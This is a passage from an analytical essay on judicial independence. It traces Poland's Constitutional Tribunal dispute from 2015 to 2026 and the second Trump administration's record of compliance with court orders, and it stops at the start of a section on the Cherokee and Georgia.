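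## 2015 to 2026: Poland's capture by ordinary majority and the difficulty of repair

Law and Justice, a national-conservative party, won Poland's parliamentary election in October 2015 with about 38 percent of the vote and 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. Amending the constitution would have taken 307 votes in a full chamber, so the party could not rewrite it as Fidesz had rewritten Hungary's. But its existing powers were enough to capture the Constitutional Tribunal. The Sejm elects the Tribunal's 15 judges by ordinary majority for single nine-year terms. New judges take their oath before the president, then the party's ally Andrzej Duda, and the government publishes the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal.

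### Ten judges for five seats

The outgoing majority, led by the liberal-centrist Civic Platform, started the dispute. Five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal were due to become vacant late in 2015, and in June the majority passed a law that let the old Sejm fill all of them. The Sejm elected five judges on 8 October, 17 days before an election the majority expected to lose.

| Seats | When the old terms ended | Who could fill them, as the Tribunal later ruled |
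|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 November, six days before the new Sejm met | The old Sejm |
| Two | 2 and 8 December | The new Sejm |

Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm declared their election void and on 2 December elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night, hours before the Tribunal was due to rule on the old majority's law. On 3 December the Tribunal decided that three of the October judges held their seats lawfully and that Duda had to swear them in, but he never did.

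*What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) sets out Law and Justice's defence that it was correcting a defeated majority's attempt to entrench itself, and that the Tribunal had no power to decide who its own members were. The complaint about entrenchment was justified for two of the five seats, but it did not justify taking the other three.

### The ruling that the government would not publish

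The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave no cases to the three judges whom Law and Justice had elected to occupied seats. That left 12 judges to hear cases. In late December parliament passed a law that required at least 13 judges in the most important cases and a two-thirds majority to strike anything down. To reach 13, Rzepliński would have had to let one of the three sit.

On 9 March 2016 the 12 judges struck down this law without following it. They reasoned that if a court had to obey a law before reviewing it, it could never review a law that stopped it from sitting. Hungary's constitutional judges had faced a similar choice in 2013, and most of them applied the new restriction.

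Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the ruling. Her government argued that the 12 judges had met in breach of the statute, so their decision was not a ruling. Activists projected the text onto the wall of her office. The government published it in June 2018, when the law in question was no longer in force, and added a note that the Tribunal had acted unlawfully.

Few kinds of defiance are easier, since Szydło only needed nobody to send a text to the printer.

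Law and Justice could then wait for vacancies. Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016, and Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges elected in December 2015, after a vote in which most of the judges present refused to take part. She let the three contested judges hear cases. Poles call them *dublerzy*, or understudies, and use the same name for the successors of the two who died. By February 2017 Law and Justice had chosen eight of the 15 judges, counting the understudies, and by 2022 it had chosen all of them.

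In October 2020 the captured Tribunal outlawed abortion in cases of severe fetal defects, which parliament had repeatedly failed to do. Huge protests followed, and the government delayed publishing the ruling for three months, using its power over publication even against judges who were on its side.

### The judicial council, the Supreme Court and the Disciplinary Chamber

The Tribunal does not appoint or discipline ordinary judges, so the party needed other laws for that. In July 2017, after large protests, Duda vetoed two of its three court bills. Parliament passed his versions of the two bills in December.

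One of the new laws let the Sejm choose the 15 judge members of the National Council of the Judiciary, the 25-member body that nominates all ordinary judges. Until then, other judges had chosen them. Parliament already filled six other seats with legislators, so it now picked 21 of the 25 members.

The other law lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65. This affected 27 of its 72 judges, including its president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Judges could ask Duda for permission to stay. The law also created a Disciplinary Chamber, which could suspend judges, cut their pay and lift their immunity from prosecution. The new council nominated all of the chamber's members.

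### What the European courts changed

The retirement rule took effect in July 2018, and Gersdorf kept coming to work. On 19 October the EU Court of Justice ordered Poland to reinstate the judges while the case was pending. More than 20 returned within days. By the end of the year Poland had repealed the rule for sitting judges.

Several things made this order effective. It came about 15 weeks after the judges had to leave, whereas Hungary's judges waited ten months for a ruling. Nobody had yet taken Gersdorf's post, and the judges were willing to return to work, so the government would have had to stop them. Local elections were two days away, and the opposition was accusing Law and Justice of leading Poland out of the EU. The party could also still gain a majority on the court without removing these judges, because it had added seats that it could fill through the new council, and the order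 did not prevent this.

The Disciplinary Chamber mattered more to the government, and there the results were worse.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Interim order to stop the chamber's disciplinary cases | The chamber went on lifting judges' immunity |
| 14 July 2021 | Interim order to stop that too | The Tribunal ruled the same day that such orders did not bind Poland |
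| 27 October 2021 | Fine of €1 million a day | Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 but kept some of the disputed rules |
| April 2023 | Fine halved for partial compliance | Fines ended with the final judgment in June |

Poland did not pay the fines, so the European Commission deducted them from EU money due to the country. They ran for 534 days at €1 million a day and 45 days at half that rate, for a total of about €556 million. The Commission was also holding back €35.4 billion in grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, more than 60 times as much. It approved Poland's recovery plan in June 2022 on the condition that Poland reform judicial discipline, and Poland abolished the chamber the next month. The timing suggests that the withheld money had more influence than the fines.

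Law and Justice did not go much further. It left the council as it was, and Poland could not claim most of its €76.5 billion in regional funding either. In January 2023 parliament passed another concession on discipline, but Duda referred it to the Tribunal, which the party had captured. Some of the judges claimed that Przyłębska's term as president had expired and would not sit under her. For months the Tribunal could not assemble enough judges to hear the case, and Law and Justice lost its chance at the money partly because of this.

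### How the Tribunal answered

Xero Flor, a company that grew turf, sued over damage by wild animals and then brought a constitutional complaint. A Constitutional Tribunal panel that included a judge elected to a seat that was already filled dismissed the complaint. In *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found "grave irregularities" in that judge's election, so the company had not had a hearing before a tribunal established by law. In November 2021, at the justice minister's request, the Constitutional Tribunal declared that the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply to its own proceedings.

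The month before, at Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's request, it had also ruled that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice read them, conflicted with Poland's constitution.

After these rulings, the government could say it was obeying a Polish court when it ignored a European one, a justification Szydło had lacked in 2016. This may be the most valuable use of a captured court for a government under pressure from abroad.

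The Court of Justice replied more than four years later, finding that the Tribunal was not independent or impartial because of how three of its judges and its president had obtained their posts (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). Wahl (2026) explains in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* that national courts cannot set EU law aside by invoking their country's constitutional identity. The judgment was formally a defeat for Poland, but Law and Justice had lost power by then, and the new government welcomed the support.

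### Repair without enough votes

A coalition led by Donald Tusk of Civic Platform won 248 seats in October 2023, fewer than the three fifths needed to override a president's veto, which is 276 votes in a full chamber. In 2024 President Duda sent the coalition's bills on the judicial council and the Tribunal to the Tribunal itself. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, succeeded Duda in August 2025 and vetoed a later bill on the council.

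Law and Justice captured Poland's courts with a smaller majority than Fidesz had in Hungary, but its changes have been harder to undo. Its allies in the courts and the presidency have protected those changes for three years, because the new government was 28 votes short of overriding a veto. Fidesz's judges and president were of little use to it in 2026, because the new government had two thirds of parliament.

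Withholding money could not solve this, because the government already wanted the reforms and the presidents who could block them had much less to gain from the money. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion based on Tusk's plans, before parliament had changed the laws.

Meanwhile the council kept nominating judges, and by 2025 it had nominated or promoted about 3,000 of the country's roughly 10,000. If courts drew panels of three at random, about two panels in three would include at least one of these judges, and the losing side could try to challenge the judgment on that ground.

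In October 2025 Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister and a former judge, published a draft law that would sort judges with disputed appointments into groups. Those who had entered the profession straight from judicial training would stay. Those whom the council had promoted would mostly return to their old posts, and those who had come from other legal professions would leave the bench. The Venice Commission issued an urgent opinion on the reform in 2026, and Drinóczi cites the draft's explanatory memorandum as an example of clear public justification. But the reform still needs President Nawrocki's signature. In November 2025 he refused to promote 46 judges, saying he would not reward those who questioned the status of other judges.

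### The takeover of October 2026

Tusk's government at first ignored the Tribunal. For more than two years it has published none of the Tribunal's rulings, and it left seats empty as judges' terms expired. Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that the coalition nominated no one until March 2026.

By September the Sejm's majority had elected eight judges, including Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk. Nawrocki swore in three and refused the other five, objecting to their qualifications or to how the Sejm had chosen them. The five held their own ceremonies, took their oaths before a notary and sent the documents to Nawrocki's office. Bogdan Święczkowski, Przyłębska's successor and a former prosecutor close to Law and Justice, would not let them work. Prosecutors charged Tribunal officials with keeping new judges out, according to Notes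 From Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026). The government also left the Tribunal out of its draft budget for 2027, as Rzeczpospolita's *Trybunał bez pieniędzy* (2026) reported.

On 30 October Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, declared that she was taking charge as the longest-serving judge, and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Police held back protesters, some of whom had cut through the fence with a power tool. Nawrocki turned back from a flight to Senegal and entered the building that night. Korwin-Piotrowska later said that the judges had chosen a Friday when both men were away to keep the social costs as low as possible, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK* (2026).

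Four days later Korwin-Piotrowska convened the Tribunal's general assembly, which needs two thirds of the judges. Only the eight new ones came. Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting* (2026) points out that two thirds of 15 is ten. Her side left the two suspended judges and the last remaining understudy out of the count, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight. If even one of those three counted, the quorum would have been nine. The meeting was therefore valid only if she had the authority to suspend the chief justice, which was the point in dispute.

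On 26 November a disciplinary panel of three judges extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months. Nawrocki had refused to swear in two of the judges. Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego* (2026) reported that Święczkowski's lawyers objected to those two and argued that none of the three could be impartial, because the application against him named them all.

Some of the new leadership's changes look like genuine repair. On 4 December the eight judges voted to assign cases in alphabetical order of the judges' names, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK* (2026). This makes it harder for a chief justice to pick sympathetic judges for a sensitive case, though the rules still allow exceptions with written reasons. The two sides disagree even on the size of the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counts 1,171 cases, while Święczkowski says that only 300 await a decision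 and the rest are still in preliminary checks.

### Whether a government may disregard a captured court

Tusk's government argues that a body with unlawfully elected members is not a court, so its decisions are not rulings. If the government had to obey it, a party that had lost an election could go on making policy through its judges. In July 2026, for example, opposition legislators petitioned the Tribunal, and it ruled that a regulation used to register same-sex marriages was partly unconstitutional. The government cannot reform the Tribunal by statute, because the president can block the bill. Szczerbiak describes this reasoning as transitional justice, meaning exceptional measures to restore the rule of law after a period of abuse.

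Law and Justice replies that the constitution makes the Tribunal's rulings final and gives no government the right to choose which ones to obey. The party calls the events of October a coup.

The Xero Flor judgment gives the government only partial support, since it concerned a panel on which an understudy had sat. If three of the 15 judges are understudies and the Tribunal draws panels of five at random, about 26 percent of panels will include no understudy. The government still publishes none of the Tribunal's rulings, on the theory that the understudies and the flawed choice of the Tribunal's presidents taint the whole Tribunal. The Court of Justice's judgment of December 2025 gives that theory much stronger support, but the government had adopted the policy well over a year earlier. Neither European court told the government to stop publishing rulings or to suspend a chief justice.

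This policy can hurt ordinary people. One unpublished ruling affects the pensions of thousands of citizens. If someone relies on such a ruling to reopen a lost case, one judge may accept the ruling while another rejects the application as premature. Rzeczpospolita's *Co z 85 nieopublikowanymi wyrokami TK?* (2026) reports that 85 rulings await publication.

The policy also resembles Szydło's in 2016. Both governments said that judges had sat in an unlawful composition and therefore had not issued a ruling. The important difference is who established the defect. Szydło relied on a law that her party had just passed and that the Tribunal was reviewing. Tusk can cite two European courts that his government does not control. If a government may ever disregard a court as captured, someone else should at least have made that finding. Law and Justice would answer that the European courts have no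 authority here, but the question would still need a better judge than the party that won the last election.

Poland's Supreme Court might have settled the dispute within Poland. On 18 November 2026, three of its chambers resolved that the Tribunal's rulings bind everyone even if the government does not publish them. Eight judges dissented on that point. But the chambers also held that a ruling counts only if every judge on the panel took the oath in the president's presence. The understudies meet this condition because Duda swore them in, but the five judges Nawrocki rejected do not.

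Notes From Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports that Żurek considers the resolution invalid because unlawfully appointed judges issued it. The chambers have 63 judges, and a prosecutor had asked to exclude 47 of them, most of whom owed their posts to the new council. Since 43 judges took part, at least 27 of them were among those he had challenged. Most of the 20 who stayed away had been appointed before the reform. A government that rejects one court as captured may therefore have to reject the next court that rules on the dispute.

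Both camps still seem to accept seven of the Tribunal's judges: the three new ones sworn in by Nawrocki, and four from the Law and Justice years whom Korwin-Piotrowska's side neither suspended nor struck off. They could form a five-judge panel, which is enough to review most laws. But the longer-serving judges have stayed away from the new leadership's general assemblies. If Poles are still as indifferent to court rulings as Driscoll and colleagues found, neither side has much reason to fear the voters over this.

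Tusk's government, which says it is restoring the rule of law, would look worse on V-Dem's compliance question than the Law and Justice government that captured the Tribunal. Tusk's government has left 85 rulings unpublished, while Law and Justice seldom lost before its own judges.

The Tribunal's new leadership will soon face the opposite problem, a government that wants its help. Nawrocki vetoed a bill to restore the abortion rules in force before 2020, and Tusk has said the Tribunal should now take up the matter. If the Tribunal ruled as he hopes, it would give the government a change it could not get through the political process, as Law and Justice's judges did on the same issue. A ruling that Tusk did not want, and that his government published, would be much better evidence of independence.

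## 2025 and 2026: court orders and the second Trump administration

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. He had already appointed three of the nine Supreme Court justices, but hundreds of federal trial judges had been appointed by other presidents and held their posts for life. Opponents brought more than 700 lawsuits in the first 15 months of his new term. His administration could not avoid hostile rulings by changing the courts, as the governments of Venezuela, Hungary and Poland had done, so it repeatedly had to decide whether to obey them.

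### How often judges found violations

Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reviewed court records for those 15 months. District judges ruled in 31 lawsuits that the administration was violating an order. That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which a court had at least temporarily blocked an administration action. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during a full term of any other recent president.

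The Washington Post had published a much higher rate, about 35 percent, in July 2025. According to NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025), the newspaper also counted misstated facts, missing documents and procedural workarounds. A third count, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), includes cases in which judges voiced concern without formally finding a violation. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) updated that study on 30 October 2026.

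Thanawala also reports more than 250 instances of noncompliance in cases brought by individual immigration detainees, in addition to the 31 lawsuits. Balls and Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026) reports that the federal judges in Minnesota, where the government carried out a large immigration operation that winter, made their own list of such instances.

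| Count | Period | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | To July 2025 | 57 of 165 lawsuits with rulings against the government | Refusals, false statements, missing documents, workarounds |
| Just Security | To September 2025 | 16 cases | Judges' findings and concerns |
| Just Security | To November 2025 | 26 cases | The same |
| Thanawala | To April 2026 | 31 lawsuits | District judges' rulings that the government was violating an order |
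| Minnesota judges | To February 2026 | 97 orders in 66 cases | Immigration cases in one district |

None of these figures gives a reliable compliance rate. A lawsuit over one grant counts as much as a lawsuit over thousands of detainees, and a judge can only find a violation that somebody reports. The judge's finding may also be wrong. In 15 of Thanawala's 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's attempt to correct or punish the violation, or both. The administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31.

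Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents seven. Some of this imbalance may come from where people sue. ProPublica found that about half of a related group of cases, in which judges questioned whether officials had acted properly, came from districts such as Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where Democratic nominees often hear challenges to the government.

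### Refusing, delaying and reading orders narrowly

Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the president could ignore court orders, but government lawyers almost never tell a judge that the administration is doing so. One of the cases closest to open refusal began in December 2025, when Judge Sunshine Sykes in California ruled against the policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official said the ruling was not binding, and the administration kept denying detainees around the country a chance of release.

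Delay is much more common, especially in immigration cases, where officials have held people past the release dates that judges had set. A delay of a few days may be due to an overworked office rather than a decision to disobey.

In other cases officials obeyed the words of an order while trying to keep the policy. Judge William Smith, whom George W. Bush appointed, had barred the Department of Homeland Security from limiting disaster money to states that helped with immigration enforcement. The department left the condition in some grants but added that it would apply only if a higher court overturned Smith's order. Smith ruled in October 2025 that this violated his order. A dispute over school mental health grants is harder to judge. After Judge Kymberly Evanson stopped the Education Department from ending the grants, it began releasing money for only six months at a time. Sixteen states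 called this evasion, and the department replied that her order did not mention a six-month limit. She had not ruled by May 2026, and some school districts had already issued layoff notices.

Misleading statements do a different kind of damage, because they erode judges' trust in the government. Judges usually presume that officials have acted properly and told the truth, since a court has few ways to find out what happened inside a government department. By November 2025 Just Security had listed more than 60 cases in which judges distrusted what the government told them. In one, a Border Patrol commander in Chicago admitted that he had lied. Hutzler, in *‘Furious’ judges are tired of assuming Trump administration’s good faith*, describes how far that trust had broken down by October 2026. Without it, the government finds every later case harder to win, even when its lawyers are telling the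 truth.

A government that obeys a court order while appealing it, or persuades a higher court to suspend it, is complying with the law even if it plainly hopes to get the ruling overturned.

### The flights of 15 March 2025

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that presidents had used only three times before, all in wartime. The administration planned to use it to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua, and El Salvador had agreed to imprison them. On Saturday 15 March, five of the men sued, and Judge James Boasberg held an emergency hearing in Washington.

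Two planes had already left when the judge ruled. He told the government's lawyer to inform his clients immediately that any plane carrying the men had to return, whether it was about to take off or already in the air. At 7:25 that evening the court issued a short written order barring the government from "removing" the men for 14 days, "as discussed in today's hearing". The planes flew on, and officials handed the men to El Salvador. More than 200 Venezuelans spent about four months in its harshest prison before El Salvador released them to Venezuela.

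Boasberg then tried to find out who had decided not to turn the planes around. The dispute was still before the appeals court 18 months later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | The Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's order because the men had sued in the wrong place |
| 16 April 2025 | Boasberg found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt |
| 8 August 2025 | Three appeals judges set that finding aside, 2–1 |
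| 14 November 2025 | The full appeals court declined to rehear the case, 8–3 |
| April 2026 | Another three-judge panel ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry, 2–1 |
| 22 June 2026 | The full court cancelled the April ruling and agreed to rehear the case |
| 29 September 2026 | The full court heard three hours of argument |

The Supreme Court's decision did not settle whether officials had committed contempt. Boasberg reasoned that people must obey an order while it is in force, even if a higher court later cancels it, as JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* reports. In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted against a rehearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) describes, but this was only a partial defeat for him. In the opinions published as D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), six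 of the 11 judges thought he had done nothing wrong, and three of those six voted against a rehearing because they believed he could continue without one.

The government named Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, as the person responsible, but she and two senior Justice Department officials, including Emil Bove, declined to give details. Boasberg also wanted testimony from Erez Reuveni, a former government lawyer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’*, Reuveni alleged that Bove had told government lawyers to ignore rulings about these deportations. Bove, whom Trump has since made an appeals judge, denies it.

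Much depends on what the written order meant. Judge Neomi Rao, who wrote the April 2026 ruling, argued that criminal contempt requires a clear and specific order, and that this one did not clearly forbid handing over men who had already left the country (AM 920 The Answer's *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation*). CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* also quotes her objecting to an open-ended inquiry into national security decisions. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority. The written order referred back to the hearing, where Boasberg had specifically mentioned planes in the air. Officials can hardly have doubted what he wanted, but by Rao's reasoning that is not enough for a criminal conviction.

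In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, Lederman (2026) argues that senior officials plotted to disable judicial review and that the April panel effectively condoned it. Many of the judges seemed sceptical of the government in September. Its lawyer told them that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*, 2026). He suggested that Boasberg refer Noem for contempt and stop there (Law360, *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*). The referral would normally go to the Justice Department, which maintains that nobody violated the order. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

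### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

On the same day, another plane took Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador. He had fled gang violence there at 16 and entered the United States illegally in 2012. In 2019 an immigration judge had barred the government from sending him back because he was likely to face persecution. The administration soon conceded that it had deported him by mistake. Reuveni, who made that admission in court, lost his job.

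On 4 April Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return. Six days later the Supreme Court, with no recorded dissent, agreed that the government had to "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador. But it told Xinis to clarify "effectuate", which might have exceeded her powers, and to respect the president's authority over foreign affairs.

The administration read the order to "facilitate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's release to mean only that it must let him in if El Salvador chose to free him. President Bukele said at the White House that he would not send him back. Bukele's refusal was a weak excuse for the administration, because the United States was paying El Salvador $4.76 million to hold Abrego Garcia and hundreds of others. When Judge Xinis demanded evidence of what officials had done, the administration gave her so little that she found a "willful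 and bad faith refusal" to answer.

The government brought him back on 6 June, eight weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, to face charges of transporting illegal immigrants. Evidently it could get him released once it had its own reason to do so. A judge in Tennessee later found grounds to presume that the prosecution was vindictive, and in December Xinis ordered his release from immigration detention. As of September 2026, the administration was still threatening to deport him. It did what the Supreme Court required, but late, and in a way that would not encourage others to sue.

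Such cases have become more common. Abrego Garcia's lawyer worked on three illegal deportations between 2008 and 2025, and his firm now gets three such cases a month. Balls and Strikes cites a Politico count of more than 170 people deported illegally, including some whose deportations broke other legal protections but not a court order. The legal site Lawfare identified at least 11 deportations in the year to April 2026 that violated a court order.

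### The tariffs that Trump gave up

The administration's largest defeat was over tariffs. In 2025 Trump imposed them on goods from almost every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the act did not authorise the tariffs. Two of Trump's appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, were in the majority.

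Trump attacked the justices bitterly, but customs officers stopped collecting the tariffs four days later. Refunds took longer. The Supreme Court had not explained how to return the money, about $166 billion, and Trump predicted years of litigation. In March the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ordered refunds, and in April the customs service opened an online system for claiming them.

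Within hours of the ruling, Trump had also announced a replacement tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a tariff of up to 15 percent to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Trump started with 10 percent, and in March his officials opened investigations that could support longer-lasting tariffs under another part of the same act. His tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars rested on a different law and were not part of the case.

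Trump had much less to gain from defying the Court because he could lawfully impose substitute tariffs. Suppose the original tariffs were worth 10 to him and the substitutes were worth 7. Defiance would then have gained him only 3. In Vanberg's rule for when governments obey courts, the value of a policy is only what the government cannot get some other way.

The government can use another law without evading the ruling, provided it meets that law's conditions. The ruling still meant that Trump could no longer threaten a country overnight with a tariff of any size or duration.

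### What judges can do about disobedience

Civil contempt puts pressure on someone to obey and ends when they do. In February 2026, Minnesota judge Laura Provinzino ordered government lawyer Matthew Isihara to pay $500 for each day that a released immigrant went without his identity documents. This was apparently the first such sanction on a federal lawyer in Trump's second term (Cole and Sneed, *Minnesota judge holds federal attorney in civil contempt*, 2026). Isihara apologised and blamed his caseload (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Holds Government Lawyer in Contempt in Immigration Case*, 2026). The documents arrived within two days, and Provinzino dropped the fine (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Says No More Excuses From Trump Lawyers in Migrant Cases*, 2026).

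The sanction worked, but it fell on a junior lawyer who had not made the policy. Ordering a senior official to answer in person can work faster. In January the chief judge in Minnesota, Patrick Schiltz, ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement to appear and explain why a detainee was still in custody. The agency released the man within hours.

Trump's own appointees have used this power too, which partisanship does not easily explain. In early 2026 one of them held the Department of Homeland Security in contempt for moving a detainee to Texas against his order, and made it pay for the man's flight home (Mediaite's *Trump-Appointed Judge Finds DHS in Contempt for Transferring Detainee*). On 25 September a Trump appointee again held the administration in contempt (Lotz's *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (2026)). Officials had deported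 an asylum-seeker to El Salvador twice, in violation of three court orders (ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026)).

Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, which is all a court can do once a plane has landed. But a judge must normally ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department may have advised the officials it would be prosecuting. If it refuses, the judge must appoint another lawyer, and in 2023 Gorsuch and Justice Brett Kavanaugh questioned whether the Constitution allows this. The president can also pardon anyone convicted of criminal contempt. In 2017 Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied a court order about immigration patrols.

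Courts also depend on the US Marshals to make arrests. The law requires marshals to carry out court orders, but Truthout points out that their director is an executive appointee. Nobody knows whether they would arrest a cabinet secretary if the attorney general told them not to. Judges have some reason to avoid testing this, since a failed arrest would show every other official that being held in contempt has no consequences.

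The threat of contempt used to be enough to make federal agencies obey court orders. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, found in 2018 that higher courts almost always blocked penalties against agencies, and that contempt findings worked mainly by shaming officials. Shame works much less well when an official's superiors treat a judge's anger as proof of the official's loyalty.

### The limit on nationwide injunctions

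Until 2025 a single district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. Presidents of both parties complained about these nationwide injunctions, which let opponents seek out one sympathetic judge among hundreds. In *Trump v. CASA*, on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that judges probably lack this power. An injunction can protect the people who sued, but not everyone in the same position. The justices left open other ways to seek broad relief, including class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group.

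The decision lets a government obey every ruling and still keep most of an unlawful policy. Suppose officials hold 10,000 people unlawfully and 500 of them sue and win. If the government releases those 500, its compliance rate is 100 percent, but 9,500 people are still detained. Each of them needs a lawyer and a judge, so the number of orders and the chances to miss a deadline both grow.

Class actions can fill the gap, but not reliably. Judge Sykes tried to secure bond hearings for detainees nationwide. In March 2026, an appeals court decided that she had probably exceeded her authority and blocked a ruling she had issued to enforce her earlier decision.

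### The administration's defence

The White House says that it complies with lawful orders and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at the conservative Article III Project, argues that officials generally obey orders, appeal them and win, and that they would be losing those appeals if they were defying orders everywhere. The Justice Department also blames unclear wording in orders, as in Boasberg's case, and accuses judges of taking over decisions that belong to the president.

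Higher courts have sided with the government in nearly half of the disputed lawsuits, so some district judges were probably going too far, and a count of their findings will exaggerate the problem. But winning an appeal does not show that the government obeyed the order before it won. The law requires people to follow an order until a court suspends or cancels it, and an administration that wins so often can usually wait for a ruling. Some of the appeals decisions also concerned only what a judge could do about a violation, not whether there had been one.

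Frequent success at the Supreme Court may even encourage officials to disobey lower courts, since they risk little by ignoring a district judge if they expect the justices to side with them eventually. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with the Court's two other liberals in June 2025, warned that the majority was rewarding disobedience.

Unclear wording is a fair excuse in the school grants case, where the order did not mention the length of grants. But it does not explain why Minnesota's judges found violations of 97 orders, many of which required something simple, such as releasing a named person.

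### How the record compares with the theories

| | Deportation flights | Abrego Garcia | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | One district judge | Supreme Court and a district judge | Supreme Court |
| Who benefited from the ruling | Foreign detainees | One foreign detainee | Importers across the country |
| What defiance required | A few officials, for a few hours | Doing nothing | Customs staff and importers, for months |
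| Lawful substitute | None as quick | Criminal charges | Other tariff laws |
| Result | The planes flew on | He returned after eight weeks | Collection stopped in four days |

The public-support theory fits this pattern fairly well. Voters were likely to notice defiance of the Supreme Court over tariffs, and businesses with money at stake would have publicized it. Detainees cannot vote, and most of their cases never make the news. But the practical differences between the cases could also explain the pattern, and three cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Importers could have refused to pay an illegal tariff, whereas the men on the planes could not refuse to fly.

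The Supreme Court may also have a better compliance record because, like the cautious court in the first section's example, it has ordered the administration to do less. It softened Xinis's wording on Abrego Garcia and has often sided with the administration in urgent cases. The tariff ruling is the best evidence against this explanation, since it mattered a great deal to Trump.

The insurance theory gives little reason to expect restraint from Trump himself. He cannot run again, and he can pardon his subordinates before he leaves office. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. His party will need fair courts after he leaves, but it does not control his decisions. The theory treats a party and its leader as one player with a long future, which poorly describes a president in his last term.

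Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Congress will then be able to summon officials and demand documents, so violations of court orders that now go unnoticed in individual case files may become public. It can also attach conditions to spending bills that Trump needs. A Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees, making it harder for him to change the courts by filling ordinary vacancies. His position will be closer to that of Truman and Nixon, who obeyed the courts when Congress would not have protected them if they had refused.

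But the new majority cannot give the courts any force of their own. A bill to put the marshals under the judges' control would face a veto. The House could impeach an official for defying a court, but removal takes two thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans. Trump controls the Justice Department and holds the pardon power until January 2029.

The election may have more effect on the people below him. An official deciding whether to hold a detainee past a deadline now has to consider the risk of a congressional hearing next year and perhaps a hostile administration two years later. A pardon might not protect a government lawyer's licence. If the full appeals court lets Boasberg continue, the officials he questions will be among the first to weigh these risks.

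## 1832 to 2026: foreign states and weaker nations as claimants

Many of the immigrants who won court orders in 2025 and 2026 could not vote, but they had relatives, employers and lawyers who could. A foreign state usually has fewer supporters among the voters of the state that made it a promise. The insurance theory predicts that rival parties will protect courts because the opposition can win the next election. A foreign claimant can never take office, so neither party has to fear what it would do in power.

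Vanberg's rule weighs the value of a policy (v) against the chance that voters notice defiance (t) times the cost they then impose (b). For an outside claimant it needs another term, r, for the harm that the claimant and its allies can do in return. The government then obeys if

t × b + r > v.

Suppose v is 4 and t is 0.7. If voters care about the claimant, so b is 10, the government obeys even when r is zero. If they hardly care, so b is 1, r must be more than 3.3. If they gain from the broken promise, b is negative and r must be even larger.

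### The Cherokee and the order to Georgia

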